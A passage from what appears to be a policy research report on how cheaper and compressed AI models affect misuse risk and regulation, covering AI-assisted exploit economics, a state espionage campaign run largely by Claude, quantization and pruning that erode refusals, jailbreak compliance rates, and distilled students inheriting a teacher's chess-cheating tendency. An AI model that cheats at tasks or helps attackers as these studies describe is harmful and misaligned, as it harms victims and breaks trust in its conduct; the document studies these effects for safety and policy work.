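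With the right method, though, extra computation can make up for a model's small size. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, then repeatedly read random groups of four and wrote an improved solution from each group. After ten rounds, its score on 30 competition maths problems had risen from 43.9% to 73.2%, about the same as the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (high), two much larger reasoning models that answered without the method.

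The small model had to write about 160 solutions to each problem, so the method is practical only when tokens are cheap. Much of the gain came from repetition, since taking the most common answer from the same number of ordinary attempts gave 68.3%. Having the model pick out its own correct answers gave only 48.2%, which again shows how much depends on the checking. On graduate-level knowledge questions, the full method added less than 6 points, probably because a model can't learn new facts by rereading its own work. Venkatraman and colleagues didn't test any harmful tasks. Their result is a reason to doubt that a small model is safe just because it scores badly on a single attempt, but it doesn't show that a small model can match a large one in cyber or biology.

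### Cyberattacks

A price cut matters most to attackers who are in it for the money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Criminals have historically concentrated on popular software and treated all victims alike. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until they pay, which works on anyone who wants their files back. A skilled attacker could earn more by studying each victim, or could look for easy flaws in programs with a few hundred users, but the human labour has cost too much to make either worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will make both profitable once the models are cheap enough. Occasional mistakes would matter little, because an attacker whose attempts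 fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the income.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, not counting the work of checking its reports. The researchers judged that attacks of this kind were probably not yet worthwhile. They noted for comparison that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of about $500 for the most similar type of flaw.

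Using language models to search stolen data was also close to breaking even. Finding passwords in half a million emails cost $1.50 with conventional software and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models. The models found about twice as many passwords, so the extra expense made sense only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. That threshold falls as inference gets cheaper. By the time of the study, GPT-4o mini already did this task better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, for less than a hundredth of the price.

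By October 2025, one type of attack had just crossed the line into profit, at least in simulation. In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues studied smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using simulated copies so that no real money was at risk. The sums were:

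- $3,476 for the whole search, or $1.22 per contract
- two exploitable flaws found, at $1,738 each
- average revenue of $1,847 per exploit, leaving a profit of $109

Because the margin was so thin, a 7% price rise would have wiped out the profit, while halving the price would have raised it about ninefold, to $978 per exploit. Two flaws are too few to estimate the rate of return reliably, and the costs cover only the model. But the search earned more than the model cost, even though it succeeded on fewer than one contract in a thousand. It also avoided much of the independence problem, because the attacker tried many different targets once each instead of one target many times.

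Xiao and colleagues expected costs to keep falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many exploits. Attackers could also save money by filtering out unpromising contracts before running the model.

Capability grew even faster than costs fell. Among contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, the share that the best models could exploit rose from 2% to 56% in a year. Extra attempts also helped newer models less than they had helped older ones. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues also found that success depended on capability when they tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of them. No other model managed this even once in the same setup,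 despite several attempts each, so a lower price on an older model would have changed little for the hardest attacks.

The best-known real case is also weak evidence about price. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed that the company had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to spies using its models. According to Anthropic's figures, summarised in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News (2025).

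A state-backed group can probably afford tokens at any recent price. The group behind this campaign saved the time of skilled hackers, and a model has to be capable enough to replace them before its price matters. The campaign counts against an assumption made by Carlini and colleagues, who had written a few months earlier that current models were unlikely to help states much because states already had the resources they needed.

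### Biology and influence operations

Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when novices can use language models as much as they like. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled a reverse-genetics workflow, in which researchers start from a known genetic sequence and investigate what it does. One group relied on the internet. The other could freely use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received four hours of training in using language models.

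Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of the tasks. The models were effectively free for participants who had them, so a price cut would not have helped them more. They lacked practical skill, and practising took weeks and used up materials however cheap the advice was.

The trial is limited evidence about today's risk. It tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have come out since. With 153 participants, it could have missed a modest effect, and novices working alone are not the only threat. Cheaper inference could help a trained team more, particularly with design work that a computer can partly check, such as proposing and ranking many protein sequences. The team would still have to make and test the best candidates. AISI suggests that extra computation may help less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, and laboratory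 work has all three problems.

Low prices seem more likely to increase harm from influence operations, because their main product is text. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that tried both to appear credible and to post in volume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, but those comments appeared to draw little attention.

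A Russian operation in the same report was more successful and relied heavily on people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The staff, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators did use ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

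Both groups could generate text cheaply, but that didn't bring them an audience. The Russian group gained more from a believable institution and a few well-chosen forgeries than the Iranian group did from mass commenting. This evidence comes from two operations that OpenAI caught, and the ones it misses may be better at using AI. It is also weak evidence about another use of cheap inference, holding long, personal conversations with many people at once.

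### What defenders gain

Low prices also help defenders, and in one respect help them more. In the smart-contract experiment, the attacker had to search about 1,400 contracts to find a vulnerable one, at a total cost of $1,738. A developer checking a single contract before release pays $1.22 for one search. The developer can also look for flaws that wouldn't be worth a thief's effort. Xiao and colleagues add that the same agents can write the repairs, and they released their benchmark partly for developers to use in testing.

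But finding flaws cheaply protects users only if someone fixes them. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of the first vulnerable contract, though an anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk and returned it to its owners. They could not find a way to contact the developer of the second, and four days after their agent discovered the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Similarly, when Carlini and colleagues warned developers about flaws in their browser extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem.

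Cheaper inference therefore favours defenders when software has active maintainers who search for vulnerabilities early and can update every copy, and attackers when it is obscure or abandoned. Carlini and colleagues expect low prices to make obscure and abandoned software a practical target.

Defenders also benefit from getting the strongest models first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Once similar models have open weights, the developer can no longer monitor their use or ban an attacker. Each further fall in the cost of running them then helps anyone who has downloaded a copy.

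## Does making a model smaller or lower-precision change how safely it behaves?

Compressing a model can change how often it refuses harmful requests, even when its benchmark scores barely change. Storing the weights at 8 bits has made little difference in most comparisons. At 4 bits, refusals can become rarer or more common, depending on the model and the compression method. Pruning and distillation can change behaviour more. These findings justify a short check of most compressed copies against their originals, but rarely a full dangerous-capability evaluation.

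### How compression can spare benchmark scores but not refusals

Quantization rounds a model's weights. A typical model stores each weight as a 16-bit number. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the memory but has only 16 possible values for each weight, stretched or shifted to fit each small group of weights. The simplest methods round every weight to the nearest value. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods, first run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors would do the most damage, then keep those errors small.

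Pruning sets individual weights to zero or deletes whole layers, and developers often retrain the model briefly afterward to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the finished answers of a larger one (the teacher), or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Some developers combine the two by pruning a large model and then training the pruned version with the original as its teacher.

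A benchmark score is an average, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. Refusals may be especially fragile because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, where a small error can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

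The sample text may matter too. If it contains no harmful requests, compression may not preserve the weights that produce refusals. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found something similar for reasoning. A Llama model scored 55% on school maths when it was pruned using reasoning problems as the sample text, and 36.9% when it was pruned using web pages. The same switch made no significant difference to quantized models, so this explanation fits pruning better than quantization.

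In distillation, a student model trained only on harmless questions has no examples of refusals in its training data, and the training may overwrite the refusal behavior it had already learned.

### Quantized models compared with their originals

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of the questions at full precision and 7.8% after a 4-bit method called QUIK. After a 2-bit method, 13.5% of answers were unsafe and another 6.3% were gibberish or repetition. QUIK reduced safety more in Mistral-7B, whose share of safe answers, as rated by an automated judge, fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. With another method, AWQ, it fell only to 83.1%.

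*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes. It covers 51 combinations of model and precision, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality score improved or stayed within two points of the original model's. Seven of the nine used the GPTQ or AWQ formats. In GGUF, another family of formats, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points at 8, 6 and 5 bits. The quality scores measured how closely answers resembled reference texts, which is a weak test of quality. One score rose by 8 points when Kadadekar compressed Llama-3.2-1B, although compression is unlikely to have improved the model.

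In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compressed the same Llama model with GPTQ, and its overall trustworthiness score fell only from 66.1% to 63.7%, whereas Kadadekar had measured a 68-point fall in refusals. Both results can be right, because Lin and colleagues scored ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness but didn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Their conclusion that 4-bit quantization lowers trustworthiness by less than 2% in models above 1.5 billion parameters therefore doesn't extend to refusals.

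A 4-bit copy can also become more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious on a test of whether a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun, with its rate rising from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

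Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have caused the same shift. Shuffled versions of the rounding errors produced an average change close to zero, while reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the change. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of errors in that copy. A different 4-bit format left both models' behaviour unchanged, so the number of bits alone can't predict how a copy will behave. This may explain why earlier studies disagree.

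In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but these changes cancelled out and the overall rates didn't change significantly. A few changed answers are therefore poor evidence that compression has harmed a model.

Larger models may tolerate far more compression. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested copies of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to as little as about 1.1 bits per weight. Every copy still refused 98% of directly harmful requests, although the smallest scored 87.7% on a general knowledge test, down from 95.2%. An independent judge found stereotypes that the refusal tests had missed in 24% of answers to open-ended questions at 4 bits and 27% at 1 bit, so compression may have added little. None of these studies tested a frontier model.

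The results for honesty depend on what researchers mean by it. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple statements correctly at full precision, 95% to 97% at 4 bits, and 68% in the worse of two 2-bit copies. This tests knowledge more than willingness to deceive. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested willingness and found that Qwen3-4B went along with 42.7% of requests to deceive at full precision and 53.7% at 4 bits, while its score for following instructions fell by only one point. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 prompts that could be chance, and a copy quantized with AWQ complied less often than the original.

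Agnihotri and colleagues also show that an automated judge can mislead. The judge rated a 4-bit copy of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as complying with 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7%, but 42% of the copy's replies were highly repetitive. Its score on a coding test had fallen from 41% to 9%, so an ordinary benchmark would have revealed the problem.

A model can behave differently even with the same weights if a provider stores its KV cache, the temporary memory it keeps during a conversation, at lower precision. But *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports sharp falls in refusals mainly at 2-bit precision.

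### Pruned models

Early comparisons favoured quantization over pruning. *LLMCBench* (2024) found that quantization preserved trustworthiness better. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) warned that compression could make a model's treatment of social groups worse even when it reduced toxic text.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers of four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. This cut the share of unsafe prompts the models refused from 66–97% to 29–51%. The models also lost nearly all their ability to do maths or call software functions, so nobody would have released them in that state.

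The change is easier to miss after retraining has restored some of these abilities. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. After retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. A safety score that averaged correct behaviour on both kinds of prompt stayed at 99% of its original value, because better treatment of harmless prompts offset the lost refusals of unsafe ones.

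The effect also depends on which weights are removed. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), researchers considered safety when choosing which weights to remove, and the refusal rate on one benchmark rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

Von Rad and colleagues put all three techniques through the same tests. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless questions. The figures below are percentages of the original model's score:

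| Technique | Llama-3.1-8B: reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 88 | 102 | 97 | 96 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 87 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 81 | 84 | 99 | 87 |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 40 | 101 | 79 | 77 |
| Distillation into a model about half the size | 61 | 84 | 57 | 72 |

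Across all 17 combinations of method and model, there was almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety (rank correlation −0.04). For example, the pruned Llama kept its safety score despite losing more than half its reasoning score. The GPTQ copy of Qwen lost 13% of its safety score, although it kept its reasoning score. The distillation figures come from a different method for each model.

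### What students learn from their teachers

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless instructions made all three student models easier to attack than before on most safety tests. In the worst cases, attacks succeeded almost three times as often. Adding refusals to the training data doesn't always prevent this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models became less safe even when they learned from a teacher's safe refusals.

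Other traits can improve. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model leaked private information in 50% of cases under one attack, compared with 97% for ordinary chat models, but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues found a small overall gain, from 54.9% to 56.5%, when they distilled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from a 7-billion-parameter one, again without testing refusals.

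Students can also pick up traits that don't appear in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said cats.

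The original experiments worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs pushes it towards the other model, even on subjects the outputs never mention.

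Later experiments make this condition less strict. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on numbers generated by a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran many trials with very small models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of trials. When they had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of trials, and the effect was usually tiny.

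Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

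Students can also pick up harmful traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher they had steered towards cheating at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Filtering the training data therefore can't guarantee that a student is free of its teacher's faults. The risk is probably highest when a developer prunes its own model and distils from the original, because the student then starts with some of the teacher's weights.

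### How large a test each technique needs

In software, a regression check tests whether something that used to work still does. For a compressed model, the tester gives the same prompts to the original and the compressed copy and compares the results. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, open-ended questions and requests to deceive. Dhoka and colleagues' results show why testers should report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately. Someone should also read a sample of replies to check that they are coherent.

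Such a check can be short. Kaya used 400 prompts to measure the change in Llama's behaviour to within about 4 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 100 prompts would give a margin of about 8 points, roughly enough to notice the falls of 12 points or more that Kadadekar found. Kadadekar also tried a quicker screen, based on changes in how a model words its refusals. It cleared 23 of 45 compressed copies and flagged all ten risky ones (the nine above and a borderline case), but Kadadekar designed it using the same data, so it still needs testing on other data.

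A regression check mainly helps people who deploy a compressed copy of a model and expect it to behave like the original. Third parties make many of these copies, so the original developer may never test them. The check does less to stop deliberate misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who wants an unsafe copy can remove the safety training. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a Llama model altered in this way, and it gave unsafe answers to 37% of the questions.

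A full dangerous-capability evaluation measures peak capability, which quantization and pruning usually don't raise. In von Rad and colleagues' main tests, every quantized or pruned copy had lower average scores than its original in both knowledge and reasoning. The original's evaluation can therefore serve as a rough upper limit on a copy's dangerous capabilities, although von Rad and colleagues tested only general abilities. If nobody has evaluated the original, evaluators should start with it.

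| Change | Regression check of behaviour | Full dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Optional, since changes have been small | No |
| 4-bit quantization or lower | Yes, for each copy | No, if the original had one |
| Pruning | Yes, after any retraining | Only if retraining adds new abilities |
| Distillation | Yes, against both the teacher and the student's earlier version | Depends on automated capability tests |

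Distillation needs more testing because the student can gain abilities. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, still well below the teacher's 95%. A developer can start with automated capability tests, which take days. If the student scores close to a teacher that has reached a capability threshold, the developer can either run the full evaluation or skip it and apply the teacher's safeguards to the student. A developer that distils from a rival's model may lack the teacher's full test results, in which case it can't use them as an upper limit on the student's abilities.

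## Do laws based on training compute cover efficient models?

Whether a developer must run such tests depends partly on whether a law covers the model. The AI safety laws enacted by December 2026 cover efficient models only in part, because coverage depends mainly on training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered model stays covered when its developer reduces the compute needed to run it, but another developer's model can reach the same capability with less training compute and fall below the threshold. EU officials can still designate that model individually, while the two state laws, as summarised below, depend on the compute figure.

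### How the EU selects models

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of any general-purpose model (usually the developer that puts it on the market) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

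A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms.

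Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking compute throughout development. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by using benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Safeguards aren't accepted as evidence that a model is harmless, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

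The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Heim and Koessler list the criteria, which include the quality of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This user criterion is the only part of the Act that covers something like the access effect, since a cheaper model may attract more users. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that officials can designate models based on their capabilities.

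Efficient models fall below the training compute threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the threshold amount and Kimi K2.5 with a little over half, although V3 outscored GPT-4 and K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5.

The legal definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't fully solve this, because the Commission says the standard will move as the best models improve. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the best model could do a year earlier, including serious help with a known weapon. The compute presumption doesn't apply, and the model doesn't match the current best models. The Commission would have to argue that its impact is equivalent to theirs, for example because of how many people use it.

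On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to models and to fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Cheaper versions of a model the EU already covers

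When a provider makes its own model more efficient, EU rules generally treat the result as the same model. The European Commission defines a model's "lifecycle" as the main training run and everything the provider later does to that model. It mentions quantization and distillation as reasons for defining a model this broadly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller, more efficient variants of a general-purpose model remain covered by the rules if the larger version was.

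The provider must assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle but need not repeat every test after every change. The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so the code remains the main practical guide to compliance.

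The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, from fuller ones. Companies that sign the code must run the lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. They choose these points themselves and justify them in their safety frameworks, and the code suggests basing them on factors such as time, training compute, inference compute and user access. A company could therefore commit to a short test whenever the cost of running its model falls tenfold, but the code doesn't require that trigger.

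Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before release and again under certain later conditions, which can include a worrying result from a lighter test. They don't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If a model's weights are unchanged, they usually wouldn't have to repeat the capability tests, but they might have to reconsider who can now afford to misuse it.

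The code also requires signatories to gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, such as forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. They should consider how much computation users can use when running the model, which matters especially for cyberattacks.

The code is more lenient with a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. The provider may skip publishing summaries of the model's safety documents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The provider may also skip independent external evaluation, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which says that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are a sensible way to compare peak capability, but they are weaker evidence about refusals, which compression can reduce without lowering the scores.

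A person or company that alters another provider's model becomes the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Quantizing a model uses almost no training compute, so someone who publishes a 4-bit copy takes on no duties under this test. Neither do most people who remove a model's safety training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

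California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes. Under a fixed threshold like this, a model modified with less compute would not count as new, however much its behaviour changed.

Heim and Koessler argue that repeating capability evaluations for every enhanced version is impractical and unnecessary if someone has evaluated the underlying model. They would repeat evaluations periodically and whenever the changes amount to a new model family. This approach fits the evidence that quantization and pruning rarely raise peak capability. The periodic evaluations also account for small improvements that add up.

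### American laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rijo explains that its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

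Few models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model under California law. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but calls this estimate speculative. If it is right, GPT-5 would not be a frontier model under the law, although OpenAI could still be a large frontier developer because of another model. A new developer with an efficient model and modest revenue would meet neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold.

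The United States has no binding federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced one in 2023, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because specialised tools can be dangerous at much smaller scales. AlphaFold, trained with about 10²⁰ operations, would have fallen below even that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

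A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice, the government has pressured individual companies. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases suggest a focus on the most capable models. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not release details, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework would cover an efficient model that only matches the capabilities of older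 ones.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under each law

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an efficient model whose main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. Its legal status could therefore depend on what other compute DeepSeek has to count.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek must add the computation used for later training that improved the model's capabilities and for generating any private synthetic data, including samples it threw away. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Low-precision arithmetic makes training cheaper but doesn't reduce the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

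An extra 3 × 10²³ FLOP would take V4-Pro over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. The same proportion would bring V4-Pro to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek could still report a lower figure in good faith, since the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

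| Rule | Does it cover V4-Pro? | What would DeepSeek have to do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models (above about 10²³ FLOP) | Yes, if DeepSeek offers it in the EU | Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; write technical documentation unless an open-source exemption applies |
| EU rules for systemic risk (above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation) | Probably, if later training added more than 3% | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model |
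| California's SB 53 (above 10²⁶ operations) | No, it used about a tenth of the threshold | Nothing for this model |
| New York's amended RAISE Act (above 10²⁶ operations) | No, for the same reason | Nothing for this model |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | Unknown | Nothing binding under the order itself |

The duties in the two EU rows differ greatly. Below the compute threshold, the developer of an open-weight model with a qualifying licence doesn't have to test it for dangerous capabilities. Above the threshold, the open-source exemption disappears and all the safety duties apply. If V4-Pro is above it, DeepSeek could contest the classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. There is some evidence for this, since V4-Pro got less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AISI's simulated network attack.

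### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter before capability evaluations, not as a full measure of danger. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever those users post.

Training compute is a useful basis for laws because developers know it early. They reserve chips and budget for a large training run months ahead, so they can notify a regulator and improve security before the model exists. Capability tests can't be run until afterward. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because a cloud company knows roughly how much computing it sold without seeing the customer's data or methods. A developer could escape a rule based on benchmarks by making its model do badly on them, but cutting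 training compute to escape a compute threshold would normally make the model worse.

A high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million. University groups and most start-ups would never spend close to $70 million on a run.

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, her 2024 paper questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy", since it is linked to risk only through prediction error and capability, and each link is inexact. But they argue that it is good enough for deciding which models to examine.

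That answer works well when the filter catches a harmless model, because the provider can test it, contest the classification and drop the extra precautions. If the filter misses a dangerous model, however, nothing obliges anyone to run the more precise tests. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, leaving time to adjust. But the compute estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 suggest that followers can move much faster than the average trend.

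This gap matters less if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs, as Pilz and colleagues argue, because regulators then learn about them from models above the compute threshold. By the time a more efficient model arrives below the threshold, testers already know roughly what a model of that level can do. But they don't know whether the new model has reached that level, and its developer has no legal duty to add the safeguards that the larger model's developer had to adopt.

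### What a compute count leaves out

Even a model's own total can mislead. In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI identifies three problems.

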